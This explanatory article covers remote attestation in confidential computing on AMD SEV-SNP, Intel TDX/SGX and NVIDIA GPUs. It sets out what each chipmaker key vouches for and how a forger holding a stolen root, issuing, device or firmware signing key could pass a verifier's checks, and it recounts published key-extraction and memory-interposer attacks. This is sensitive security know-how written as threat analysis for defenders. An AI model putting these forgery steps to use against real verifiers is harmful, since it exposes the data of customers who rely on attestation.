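# What a stolen chipmaker root or firmware signing key would let an attacker forge

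## What a chip's signed report tells someone far away

Confidential computing is a family of processor features that protect data while a program is using it. Disk encryption protects stored data and network encryption protects data in transit, but an ordinary processor needs its data in readable form, so whoever controls the machine can copy it from memory. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell chips meant to prevent this. AMD's server processors, for example, use a key that the machine's operator never holds to encrypt everything a protected program keeps in main memory.

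Encryption alone does not protect a customer who cannot see the machine, because a dishonest operator could run the customer's program on unprotected hardware and claim otherwise. The chip therefore also signs a statement about the code it has started, and the customer checks the signature remotely using certificates from the chipmaker. The check depends on a few secret keys that the chipmaker guards. Someone who stole one of these keys could sign false statements that pass the check, and the harm would depend on what customers conclude from a genuine statement.

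### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a digest. SHA-384, the function AMD uses here, produces a 48-byte digest. Changing one byte of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, so a digest can identify a file.

Digital signatures use a pair of keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. Signing a message requires the private key, and anyone with the public key can check whether a signature matches the message. A successful check shows only that someone able to use the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not show who signed them or whether the message is true.

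A stranger also needs to know whose public key it is. They can learn this from a certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to a name or a device. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, forming a chain that has to end at a key the stranger already trusts. In AMD's chain, a root key signs the certificate of an issuing key, the issuing key signs certificates for device keys, and each chip's own device key signs its reports.

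### The enclave and its measurement

AMD's current technology is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization, Secure Nested Paging), introduced with its third-generation EPYC server processors in 2021. It protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. One cloud server may run dozens of virtual machines, managed by a program called the hypervisor that can normally read and change everything inside them.

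*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the two mechanisms that protect a virtual machine's memory under SEV-SNP. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, generates a random memory key for each protected machine, and the chip's memory controller uses that key to encrypt the machine's data before it leaves the chip for main memory. The hardware also keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, so that a protected machine reading its own private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error. A virtual machine protected this way is an enclave. Intel's TDX protects whole virtual machines in a similar way, while its older SGX protects a region inside a single program.

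The enclave does not start out secret. The hypervisor hands over the initial code, and could hand over altered code, so the Secure Processor hashes each 4-kilobyte page as it goes in. If D is the digest so far, the next one is

D′ = SHA-384(D, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

and the last value in the series is the measurement. Because every step takes in the one before, the same pages in a different order, or at different addresses, give a different result. In a typical launch the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel with its start-up files and command line, and the processor's starting state. It does not cover what the machine loads later from a disk or over the network.

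### One report, field by field

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an analysis program in a virtual machine that it rents from a cloud company. The hospital is the verifier: it checks the attestation report and decides whether to trust the machine. (The survey by Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues (2022), *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*, splits these roles between a verifier and a "relying party" that acts on the result.)

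The hospital first sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The program inside the enclave creates a fresh key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and asks the Secure Processor for a report containing the hash. The request passes through the hypervisor in encrypted form, so the hypervisor can block it but cannot edit it. What comes back is a file of about one kilobyte. These are its main fields, with the sizes that AMD gives in its firmware specification:

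| Field | Size | Where the value comes from | What the hospital compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 48 bytes | Secure Processor, at launch | The digest it expects for this code |
| Report data | 64 bytes | Code inside the enclave | The hash of its nonce and the enclave's public key |
| Policy | 8 bytes | Settings fixed at launch | Its own rules, such as debugging switched off |
| Firmware versions | Four values of 8 bytes | Secure Processor | The lowest versions it accepts |
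| Chip identifier | 64 bytes | The chip | The identifier in the chip's certificate |
| Signature | 512 bytes reserved | The device key | The public key in the chip's certificate |

The signature covers the first 672 bytes, which is everything except the signature itself, but the signed fields are not all equally trustworthy. The firmware copies the report data field without interpreting it, and another field holds 32 bytes that the hypervisor chose. An operator can also set the chip identifier to zero. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, reports from shared machines in Amazon's cloud are signed with a different kind of key, which AMD issues for a cloud provider and which does not identify the individual chip.

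Each version field combines the security version numbers of several pieces of AMD firmware, which rise when AMD fixes a flaw. The four fields record the firmware running now, the firmware at the enclave's launch, the lowest level to which the chip can be rolled back (the rollback limit), and a "reported" level to which the device key is tied. The hypervisor sets the reported level, but it can't use it to overstate the level of the running firmware. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), a set of AMD slides, gives the rule that the reported level never exceeds the rollback limit, which never exceeds the running level. A hospital that requires a minimum reported level therefore sets the same minimum for the rollback limit and the running firmware.

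### The six steps of the check

Asad and colleagues divide the verifier's work into six steps.

1. The hospital receives the report, usually over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
2. It reads out the chip identifier, the reported firmware level and the processor model, which together determine the certificates it needs.
3. It downloads from AMD the certificates of the root key and the issuing key, the certificate for this chip at this firmware level, and the list of certificates that AMD has revoked. AMD makes the chip's certificate on request and does not store it, as AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) explains.
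4. It follows the chain. The root certificate must match a copy that the hospital already had, the root key must have signed the issuing key's certificate, and the issuing key must have signed the chip's. The hospital also checks the dates, the revocation list, and that the chip's certificate names the same chip and firmware level as the report.
5. It hashes the signed part of the report and tests the signature with the public key from the chip's certificate.
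6. It compares the contents with what it expects, as in the last column of the table.

The verifier's earlier copy of the root certificate matters because if it downloaded the root each time and trusted whatever arrived, it would accept an entirely forged certificate chain from anyone able to tamper with its network connection.

The last step needs reference values, which are the measurements and versions that the hospital accepts as good. The hospital has to compute the right measurement in advance from its own copy of the software. This works only if building the software twice gives identical bytes, and even one differing timestamp inside a file prevents a match.

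The nonce in the report data stops the operator from replaying a genuine report from last month, made before the enclave shut down. The hash of the public key, also in the report data, stops the operator from passing off a fresh, genuine report from a real enclave while the hospital's connection ends somewhere else. With both in place, the hospital encrypts the patient records to a key that, if the report is accurate, exists only inside the enclave it has just checked.

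### Five premises

"If the report is honest" covers a good deal. For the hospital to conclude that its expected code is running out of the operator's reach, all of the following have to be true:

1. The signature on the report is valid.
2. Only a genuine chip holds the signing key.
3. That chip runs firmware that its maker approved.
4. The firmware put the true measurement into the report.
5. The hardware isolates the measured code from everyone else on the machine.

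Calculation can establish only whether the signature is valid, which the verifier does in steps four and five of the check. The chip's certificate shows that AMD tied this public key to this chip at this firmware level, but not where the private key is today. Someone with a copy of the key on a laptop could make equally valid signatures, and the revocation list would help only after AMD had learned of the copy and listed the certificate. The verifier therefore has to assume that only the genuine chip holds the key, and that assumption has failed at least once. Asad and colleagues recount how researchers, using software alone, extracted the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive their device keys. That secret is enough to forge reports for any firmware version.

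The hospital can partly check that the chip is running approved firmware. The chip uses the firmware's version numbers to derive its device key, so each version gives a different key and needs its own certificate. But the hospital sees only the version numbers, not the firmware itself. The chip runs only firmware signed with AMD's firmware signing key, and the hospital assumes that this key has been used to sign only what AMD meant to release and that AMD's approved firmware has no serious security hole.

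The report contains no independent check on the measurement. The Secure Processor's firmware computes the measurement, writes it into the report and signs the report, so an attacker who controlled that firmware could write any value. AMD's security bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes flaws that might have let someone with physical access run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD began releasing fixes in December 2025.

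The hospital can also check the report's isolation settings. The policy field shows whether debugging is off, and another field shows whether the chip hides even encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The hospital must again assume that the circuits enforce these settings. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, malicious start-up firmware on the motherboard could leave the chip's memory routing open to later changes, which let a cloud host read an enclave's memory and forge its reports. The attack broke isolation and made the reported measurement unreliable without requiring a stolen key.

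AMD's firmware specification states that a successful signature check proves that the report data came from the enclave the report describes. That is right only for a reader who already accepts every item that follows the valid signature in the list.

Even if all five premises are true, the report supports only a limited conclusion. The measurement identifies the code but not its quality, so a program with a back door still has a valid measurement. It also reflects only the program as it was at launch. If an attacker breaks into the program an hour later through a flaw in its code, a new report will contain the same measurement.

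### What the vendors leave out

AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand a hostile operator with complete control of the host's software. Such an operator can read and write any part of the host's memory, remap the enclave's addresses, and pause the enclave or copy its encrypted state. The design aims to keep the enclave's data secret and unaltered through all of this. It does not try to keep the enclave running, since the chip can't stop the operator from switching the machine off.

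The threat model also excludes flaws in the customer's own software and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, power use or patterns of memory access. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD classed every side-channel technique in a new academic paper as out of scope and advised programmers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

The exclusion of physical attacks matters most to an attacker who wants to steal a key or manage without one. AMD covers what Singh's *SEV SNP* calls "offline" physical attacks, such as removing memory modules and reading them elsewhere, but not tampering with the hardware while it runs. In October 2025 researchers reported that a device placed on the connection between processor and memory could expose encrypted data on current servers. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*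 (2025), AMD announced no plan for mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek noted that Intel took the same position. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such equipment at under $1,000.

The December 2025 fixes addressed an attack that AMD itself placed outside the SEV-SNP threat model, and newer firmware now checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and records the result in the report. The threat model still generally excludes physical attacks. As Asad and colleagues point out, it treats the cloud company as untrusted when operating the hypervisor but trusted as the owner of the building. Rezabek and colleagues add that the report gives no evidence of location. A verifier would therefore accept a report from a chip in a hostile operator's workshop, where physical attacks are easy, as readily as one from the same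 type of chip in a guarded data centre, where they are unlikely.

The design requires trust in the chipmaker, and no setting removes that requirement. The hospital relies on AMD to have put no back door in the silicon, to keep its root keys secret, to write sound firmware and to issue authentic certificates. Asad and colleagues describe this as exchanging trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. In the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) asked readers to take each description of the technology as a goal it strove for, with no guarantee that the product fully achieves it.

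## The keys a chipmaker holds and what each one vouches for

The hospital trusts AMD to keep several kinds of secret. AMD uses some to sign certificates for chips, and others to sign the firmware that chips will run or the lists that tell a verifier which firmware is acceptable. Anyone who has one of the remaining secrets can compute a signing key from it, though these secrets are not used for signing themselves. Intel and NVIDIA hold similar secrets under other names. What a thief could forge depends on which secret they stole.

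### Root keys and issuing keys

AMD gives each line of server processors its own root key, including those code-named Milan, Genoa and Turin (the third, fourth and fifth generations of EPYC), though Siena, a smaller relative of Genoa, uses Genoa's. Someone who stole the Milan root key could certify counterfeit Milan chips but not counterfeit Turin chips. A company whose own machines are all Turin would still be exposed if its verifier also accepted reports from Milan chips.

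Asad and colleagues write that AMD uses the root key only to certify an issuing key for each processor family, but the root key's certificate also allows it to sign revocation lists. A thief could therefore sign a list that leaves out a key AMD had revoked.

AMD makes each chip's certificate when someone asks for it, so a service that answers requests from the internet must be able to use the issuing key at any hour. The root key can stay offline for years at a time. The issuing key is therefore more exposed, and it is almost as useful to a forger because verifiers accept any chip certificate it signs. Both keys have certificates that last 25 years.

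Intel's chain has the same structure. CENSUS, in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), traced it on TDX machines in Google's cloud. Intel's root key certifies an issuing key, which certifies a key for each processor. Intel uses the same root key for SGX and TDX, so a thief who had it could certify a counterfeit of any Intel processor with either feature.

### The key in each chip

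An AMD device key signs attestation reports directly. Intel's system uses two keys, and two small SGX programs that Intel writes and signs. Rezabek and colleagues and CENSUS describe the sequence for a TDX virtual machine:

1. The processor makes a report about the virtual machine that only software on the same computer can check.
2. The quoting enclave, which runs outside the customer's virtual machine, creates an attestation key.
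3. The provisioning certification enclave derives another key, the provisioning certification key, from the processor's secrets and its firmware level. It uses this key to vouch for the attestation key.
4. Intel's online service supplies a certificate for the public half of the provisioning certification key.
5. The quoting enclave signs the virtual machine's report with the attestation key, which turns it into a quote that a distant verifier can check.

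The provisioning certification key is the device key in this system, but it never signs quotes. A thief who had it could create an attestation key, certify it and use it to sign any number of false quotes. In AMD's design, the device key signs reports directly, so the thief could forge them without creating another key.

Either stolen key would work for only one chip at one firmware level. Asad and colleagues explain that the key for one AMD firmware version does not reveal the key for any other, so a verifier could reject the stolen key by requiring newer firmware. An attacker can also steal a device key without breaking into the chipmaker. Rezabek and colleagues cite attacks in which researchers with physical access to a machine extracted its SGX attestation keys, and the same attacks affect TDX.

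Theft of an AMD chip's device key may expose stored data as well as allow false reports. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes a service through which an enclave can ask the chip for an encryption key, for instance to protect its disk. The chip computes that key from the device key, the enclave's privilege level and, if the enclave asks, its measurement and other launch settings. The device key is the only secret input on AMD's list, so a thief who has it could probably recompute the enclave's encryption keys and read data the enclave stored earlier.

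NVIDIA gives each GPU that supports confidential computing its own key at manufacture and certifies the public half. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, separate from the processor's report on the virtual machine. A hospital that runs its analysis on a GPU needs both reports, so it depends on two companies' keys. Someone who stole an NVIDIA key could pass off something else as a genuine GPU, but could not forge the processor's report.

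### Secrets that yield keys

The chipmaker can compute some device keys without having the chip. CENSUS describes two secrets that Intel fuses into every processor, the root provisioning key and the root seal key. Intel keeps a copy of only the first. The provisioning certification key depends on the root provisioning key, so Intel can compute it for any processor and certify it in advance.

CENSUS claims that only Intel has access to the private half of the provisioning certification key. That cannot be right if, as Rezabek and colleagues describe, an enclave on the machine derives the key and signs with it. The processor and Intel can each compute it. CENSUS is still right to warn that Intel could use this key to vouch for a replacement attestation key, and the certificate chain would remain valid. CENSUS sent its first version to Intel and Google for comment and kept the warning in the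 version it published nine days later.

AMD's documents suggest, but do not state, that it keeps each chip's secrets. Its key service will produce a certificate for any chip at any permitted combination of version numbers, including versions higher than any firmware yet released. For Milan and Genoa, three of the version numbers can run from 0 to 127 and the fourth from 0 to 255, which makes more than 500 million combinations per chip. Storing that many public keys for every chip would be impractical. It would be far easier to compute each key on request, which requires the chip's secret or something equivalent.

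Stealing such a store would be much worse than stealing one device key, because the thief could sign as any chip whose key is in the store, at any firmware level. It would also be harder to spot than stealing the issuing key, because the thief could use the certificates that AMD or Intel issues to everyone instead of making false ones.

### Loaded keys

Some cloud companies don't want customers to be able to tell which physical chip they are using. For them AMD offers a substitute for the chip's own key, the kind that signs reports from Amazon's shared machines. AMD calls it a versioned loaded endorsement key, or loaded key. In its *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), AMD describes a 256-bit seed that is unique to each pairing of a cloud provider and a processor line. AMD keeps the seed. The provider names a chip and a firmware level, and AMD's service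 computes the key material for that level from the seed. It then encrypts the result with a transport key derived from a secret unique to that chip. The provider passes the encrypted package to the chip, whose firmware can then sign reports with the loaded key. (The transport key is further evidence that AMD can compute chip secrets, since its service must be able to produce a key that the chip can also derive.)

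Every machine that the provider runs on the same processor line and firmware level thus has the same signing key. A separate issuing key signs the certificate, which names the cloud provider but contains no chip identifier. The report may still include one, but the certificate has no identifier to check it against, so a forger with a loaded key could put any value there.

A chip's own key is supposed to exist only in that chip, and perhaps also with its maker, but a loaded key may be shared by thousands of machines at once. A flaw that exposed the shared key on one machine would expose it for all of them. Once a loaded key is known to have leaked, the verifier can't reject just the suspect chip. It has to reject every report signed with that key, including those from the provider's uncompromised machines.

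The certificate may even make a forged report more convincing. An ordinary report gives no evidence of where the chip is, and a certificate that names a well-known cloud company appears to provide it. But a thief who has the loaded key gets that certificate with no extra work, so a verifier that accepted a report for that reason could be accepting a forgery.

The provider's name also limits the damage, because a thief with one provider's loaded key could only claim to be that provider. Each report has a field showing which type of key signed it, so a verifier whose machines are elsewhere can refuse loaded keys altogether. Customers of the affected provider may not have that choice, because the provider can stop an enclave from using the chip's own key.

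AMD identifies each provider by the certificate that the provider's computer presents when it connects to the key service. That credential is also worth protecting, although the key material obtained with it is encrypted for one particular chip.

### Keys that approve firmware

Like AMD, NVIDIA signs the firmware that its GPUs run, and Intel signs both its processor updates and the TDX module, the software that manages protected virtual machines. The chip checks these signatures because it has no other way to verify that its maker approved the code. They do not certify any chip or report.

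A thief with the firmware signing key could get a genuine chip to accept malicious firmware, which could then write a false measurement or access the chip's attestation secrets. The signer also chooses the security version number, so the thief could make the firmware appear as new as they liked. An Intel quote gives the verifier slightly more to check than an AMD report because it contains a hash of the TDX module as well as version numbers. A verifier that accepts only listed hashes would reject an unfamiliar module, as long as the Intel-signed code that hashes the module reports the correct hash.

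Intel also holds a key for signing its two SGX programs. The processor uses the signer's identity when it derives an enclave's keys, which lets Intel reserve the provisioning certification key for its own program. An attacker who stole that program's signing key could make a genuine processor treat the attacker's code as Intel's.

### Keys that sign lists and verdicts

The verifier also needs someone to supply its reference values. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary for remote attestation, in which an endorser vouches for the device and a reference value provider supplies these values. A chipmaker often does both jobs, but with different keys.

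Intel publishes signed lists that grade combinations of version numbers, for instance as up to date or out of date. NVIDIA publishes signed reference manifests of the measurements expected from each release of its GPU firmware and driver. With SEV-SNP, customers do more of this work themselves. Cloud companies can also supply reference values. CENSUS needed a tool from Google to reproduce the measurement of the virtual firmware on its test machines, and part of that firmware's source code remained opaque.

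A thief with the key that signs a chipmaker's list of good firmware could add malicious firmware to the list, but a chip would not run it without a signature from the firmware signing key. The thief could, however, list an old release with a known security hole as up to date, run it on a genuine chip and exploit the hole. The theft therefore helps most against chips whose earlier firmware had serious flaws.

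Instead of checking the report themselves, some customers send it to an online service, such as Intel Trust Authority or NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. CENSUS describes Intel's service as an additional trust anchor and advises clients to check the signature on the verdict and compare its contents with the original quote. A thief with the service's signing key could sign a favourable verdict for a machine that had produced no quote. To guard against faulty verification software, Sadri Sinaki and colleagues include a hash of the checking code in their system's signed result. Like most verifier designs, theirs assumes that the chips' attestation is sound and that the certificate infrastructure behind it is secure.

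### What each theft would break

The table lists each secret alongside the premises a verifier relies on. The last column shows whether a thief needs a genuine chip to use the stolen secret.

| Stolen secret | What it signs | Premise that fails | Reach of the damage | Genuine chip needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Issuing keys' certificates; for AMD, also revocation lists | Only a genuine chip holds the signing key | AMD: one processor line, or two for Genoa's key. Intel: every SGX or TDX processor | No |
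| Issuing key | Chips' certificates | Only a genuine chip holds the signing key | AMD: the lines under its root. Intel: every processor it certifies | No |
| Device key | AMD: reports. Intel: a statement vouching for the attestation key | Only a genuine chip holds the signing key | One chip at one firmware level | No |
| Chipmaker's store of chip secrets | Nothing, but it yields device keys | Only a genuine chip holds the signing key | Every chip in the store, at any firmware level | No |
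| Loaded key | Reports | Only a genuine chip holds the signing key | One provider's machines on one processor line and firmware level | No |
| Seed for loaded keys | Nothing, but it yields loaded keys | Only a genuine chip holds the signing key | One provider's machines on one processor line, at any firmware level | No |
| Firmware signing key | Firmware | The chip runs firmware that its maker approved; a true measurement and isolation may fail with it | Every chip that accepts the key's signature | Yes, at least at first |
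| Key for reference values or security status | Lists of acceptable firmware | None directly, but the verifier no longer rejects firmware with known flaws | Every verifier that uses the list | Yes |
| Verification service's key | Verdicts | None, because the customer accepts a verdict without any report behind it | Every customer who relies on the verdict alone | No |

A thief who can imitate more chips can't necessarily fool more verifiers. One device key may be enough to fool a verifier that accepts any genuine chip, and a root key adds little in that case. A root key is more useful when the verifier requires a particular chip, or when the thief wants to appear to have thousands of different ones.

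Certificates made with a stolen root or issuing key also have to reach the verifier. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a request that returns a report together with certificates supplied by the hypervisor. A verifier that used those certificates would receive whatever the hypervisor's operator had put there. It would not receive the thief's version if it downloaded the chip's certificate from AMD every time.

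### How the chipmakers guard them

AMD describes its key service as a system of hardware security modules with supporting hardware and software. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and signs with it internally, so the key is never exposed to the computers connected to it. Asad and colleagues write that AMD keeps its root keys in such modules, and CENSUS writes that Intel does the same with its root provisioning keys.

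A module makes a key hard to copy, but the module still signs what an authorised user submits. Someone who took over the computers that send requests to AMD's issuing key might get a false chip certificate signed without extracting the key. One certificate for an invented chip is enough to back an unlimited number of false reports, and AMD's certificates for individual chips last seven years.

Secrets that the chipmaker shares with its chips are harder to contain. Intel's root provisioning key has to reach the factory, where Intel fuses it into the processor, so it can't exist only in the module. According to CENSUS, Intel encrypts the fused copy with a wrapping key that all processors of the same microarchitecture share. A thief couldn't sign anything with the wrapping key alone, and would still need the encrypted secret from each chip they wanted to imitate.

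AMD does not state in its two certificate specifications how many employees must approve a use of the root key, where the modules and their backups are, or whether an outside auditor inspects them. Those documents also do not cover the firmware signing keys. A customer therefore knows that AMD uses suitable equipment for at least some of its keys, but has little evidence about the people and procedures around it.

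### Theft, insider misuse and compulsion

A false certificate looks the same to a verifier whether an intruder, an employee or a government obtained the signature. Which precautions help depends on who obtained it and who might notice.

An intruder who copies a key can use it elsewhere without the chipmaker seeing the signatures, so the chipmaker's best chance of noticing is during the break-in. If the intruder can only send signing requests to the security module that holds the key, each request passes through the chipmaker's own systems, where careful logging could reveal it.

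An employee who approves certificates or releases firmware may not need to break in, because they could slip a false item in among the real ones and the request would look routine. Requiring several people to approve each signature makes this harder to do, and keeping the logs away from the signers makes it harder to hide. Colleagues are the most likely to notice, since outsiders have little to compare a false item with. For example, AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so the serial number cannot show whether a certificate came out of the normal process.

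Instead of stealing a signing key, a government can try to make the company sign software for it. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get past the passcode protections on an iPhone, but did not require Apple to hand over its key. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could have forced Apple to comply.

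Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and the US government could make a similar demand of them for a single signed certificate or firmware image. Hardware security modules and approval rules would not prevent this, because the people in charge of them would be carrying out the order. Staff and lawyers would know, but a secrecy order could stop them from telling customers. There would be no stolen key or intrusion to detect, and a verifier in another country would see only a valid signature.

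## Counterfeit reports from machines with no enclave

Suppose the cloud company that rents the server to the hospital obtains one of AMD's secrets. It could run the hospital's analysis program in an ordinary virtual machine, where the company's staff can read everything in memory, and write the attestation report with its own software. The report would be counterfeit, meaning that it has a valid signature but did not come from any enclave. If the hospital accepted it, the hospital would encrypt patient records to a key the company already had.

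The unprotected virtual machine in this example is an emulated enclave, which is ordinary software that imitates an enclave and gives its operator full access to what runs inside.

### Why an imitation is enough

A remote customer can observe little of what a program inside an enclave does. The program calculates, exchanges messages over the network, and occasionally asks the Secure Processor for a report or a storage key. An emulator can run the same program and answer those requests itself. It can forge everything except a signature that matches a certificate from the chipmaker. In 2020, van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin stole a signing key from an Intel SGX processor. *SGAxe*, their paper on the attack, describes the key as the only difference between a secure enclave on genuine hardware and a malicious simulator.

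The forged report also has to contain the measurement that the hospital expects, but this measurement isn't secret. The hypervisor loads the program's first pages, so the company has everything that goes into the hash and can recompute it. The company could also start the program once in a real enclave and copy the measurement from the genuine report. If the developers publish their source code and build it reproducibly so that the hospital can compute the measurement itself, a forger who has never hosted the program can compute it too.

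The forger does not have to run the hospital's program, because nothing connects the measurement in a counterfeit report to the code on the machine. Running it is still convenient, because the hospital then gets correct results and has no reason to investigate while the company copies the records from memory.

### Passing the check with one chip's key

A forger who has the device key of one AMD chip, at one firmware level, would meet the hospital's six steps as follows.

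1. **The hospital receives the report.** The forger makes the key pair for the encrypted connection and keeps the private half. The hospital's nonce is a constraint, because nobody can sign a suitable report before seeing it. The forger therefore needs the device key, or continuing access to something that signs with it, for every new session.
2. **It reads the chip identifier and firmware level.** The forger has to enter the identifier of the chip whose key they stole and the reported firmware level that goes with the key. Any other values would lead the hospital to a certificate for a different key.
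3. **It downloads the certificates and the revocation list.** The forger does nothing here, because AMD's service supplies a genuine certificate for the stolen key. A revocation list that covered the certificate would stop them, but it is hard to see how AMD could single out one chip this way. Such lists normally identify certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every chip certificate the number zero.
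4. **It follows the chain.** Every certificate is genuine, so the signatures, dates and names all agree.
5. **It tests the signature.** The forger signed with the matching private key, so the test succeeds.
6. **It compares the contents.** The forger enters the expected measurement, the hash of the nonce and their own public key, and a policy that forbids debugging. They can also choose the values for the running firmware and the rollback limit, provided that neither breaks AMD's rule about the order of the levels. AMD ties the device key only to the reported level.

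The hospital can still reject this forger by requiring a reported level newer than the stolen key's, or by accepting only chips on a list that excludes this one. Raising only the minimum version for the running firmware would not help, because the forger writes that version into the report.

### Passing it with an issuing key or the root key

A thief with AMD's issuing key does not need any real chip's key, because they can generate a device key on their own computer and sign a certificate for it.

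1. The nonce still forces the forger to sign a new report for each session, but they sign with the device key they made. They need the issuing key only once, to certify that device key, and could have used it months earlier.
2. The forger can invent a chip identifier and claim any firmware level. The only limit is the processor line that the issuing key covers.
3. This is the hardest step for the forger, because a hospital that asks AMD for the certificate will not receive the false one. If the identifier belongs to a real chip, AMD returns that chip's true public key, and the signature test fails later. If the chip does not exist, AMD would presumably return nothing. The forger needs a hospital that accepts whatever certificates arrive with the report, or some way to tamper with the download. The revocation list can also stop them if AMD has listed the issuing key's certificate, though the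 hospital would then reject the genuine chips under that key as well.
4. The chain holds, because the root key really did sign the issuing key's certificate and the issuing key really did sign the false one. The forger chose the dates and names in the false certificate.
5. The signature matches the forger's own public key.
6. The forger can now fill in every field, including the reported firmware level, so demanding newer firmware no longer excludes them.

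A forger with the root key also creates their own issuing key. In the first two steps, they answer the nonce with their own device key and describe an invented chip, just as a thief with the issuing key would. In the third, they deliver certificates for the false issuing key and the false chip. If AMD has published revocations that would block the forgery, they also deliver a substitute revocation list signed with the root key. In the fourth, the chain ends at the root certificate the hospital already had, which gives no protection because the forger has the matching private key. The signature and contents then pass.

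A hospital that also keeps its own copy of AMD's real issuing certificate would notice that the forger's is different, so a thief with the issuing key would have a better chance of fooling it than one with only the root key. AMD can't reliably revoke the root key with a revocation list, because a thief who has that key can sign a competing list. The hospital would have to stop trusting the root certificate.

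### Replayed reports, relayed reports and deceived firmware

Other attacks also give a verifier a false picture with a valid signature, but they need different resources and have different remedies.

The hospital's nonce lets it detect a replay, in which the attacker presents a genuine report from an earlier session. The nonce does not protect against a counterfeit report, because the forger receives the nonce before signing and can include it.

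In a relay, the attacker passes the hospital's nonce to a real enclave on another computer and returns that enclave's fresh report as their own. This works only if the hospital fails to check the public key in the report against its own encrypted connection, or leaves the check to software the attacker controls.

The chip's firmware can also sign a false report if an attacker changes the data it works from. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) demonstrates this with the attack on AMD's memory routing that Tom's Hardware reported, which requires no physical access to the hardware. The researchers started an approved virtual machine and saved the encrypted measurement that the Secure Processor had stored for it. Then they started an altered machine and replaced its stored measurement with the saved one. The processor signed a report containing the approved measurement, and the researchers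 report that the method worked every time.

They tested it on one server with a fifth-generation EPYC processor because they had no suitable motherboard for the third or fourth generation. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and told them it could be mitigated.

DDRop, an attack that a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, achieves a similar result with hardware. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attacker controls the server's software and briefly opens the machine to insert an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and costs under $200 to build. The board silently discards selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX,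 the team used this to overwrite a virtual machine's launch measurement, which would let a machine under the attacker's control pass as a trusted one. The Hacker News reports that the team also read a victim's memory and switched the victim into debug mode, but only in TDX's default protection mode.

DDRop works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. An earlier device, Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4. Keysight (2025) reports that Battering RAM cost under $50 and, like DDRop, falsified the attestation of SEV-SNP machines.

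In Fabricked and DDRop, the signing key stays inside the chip, so the attacker needs control of a working processor for every false report. If the chipmaker repairs the flaw in firmware and raises the security version number, verifiers can refuse machines without the repair. A thief who has stolen the key can use it on any computer and would still have it after the repair.

These attacks can, however, expose data that a counterfeit report cannot. Schlüter and colleagues also switched on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation, which gave them access to all its memory. This took an average of 1.59 milliseconds over 1,006 trials.

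### Stolen signing keys in 2020 and 2021

Researchers have tested counterfeit reports with real stolen keys. Van Schaik and colleagues used a desktop computer that had all of Intel's security updates and that Intel's attestation server had rated as trusted. A processor flaw let them read the memory of Intel's quoting enclave and obtain the machine's attestation key. They needed control of the operating system but no special equipment. They then changed a copy of Intel's quoting program to sign any report without checking its origin.

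To show how little the signature proved, the researchers filled a report with arbitrary text. The measurement field read "This enclave should not be trusted", the field for the developer's identity held the title of their paper, and the report data held a nursery rhyme. Intel's attestation server returned the status OK and signed its answer, so anyone who trusted Intel's key could verify that Intel had approved the quote.

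Intel's server checked the signature and the processor's state, and left the measurement for the customer to check. A verifier with reference values would have rejected this quote, but a real forger would have entered the right measurement. In a second test, the researchers used a computer that had failed attestation because of a known flaw in its graphics hardware. With the stolen key, it passed as the first computer.

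The answer depended on which version of Intel's interface the customer used. Version 3 returned OK, while version 4, then new, added a warning that the enclave might need further protection in its software. Van Schaik and colleagues expected most operators to use the older version or ignore the warning, as the messaging service Signal already did.

Signal, another case study, planned to match users' contacts inside an SGX enclave so that the company running the server could not read anyone's address book. With a stolen key, the server's operator could have shown users a forged report that passed verification while reading the contact lists they uploaded.

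A year later, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, extracted the secrets behind AMD's device keys from three generations of server processors. Their main tools were a controller costing about $30 and a programmer costing about $12, and they prepared the newest processor in under four hours. The attack required physical access to a processor, but an attacker could use any processor of the right type, including one they had bought, and then use the stolen key against customers of machines they had never been near.

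As proof, the researchers published signatures of their paper's title, which anyone can check with public keys from AMD's server. They did not send a counterfeit report to a customer. This is weaker evidence than Intel's signed OK, because no verifier checked a complete report. But AMD's device key signs reports directly, so someone who can sign a paper's title with it can also sign a report.

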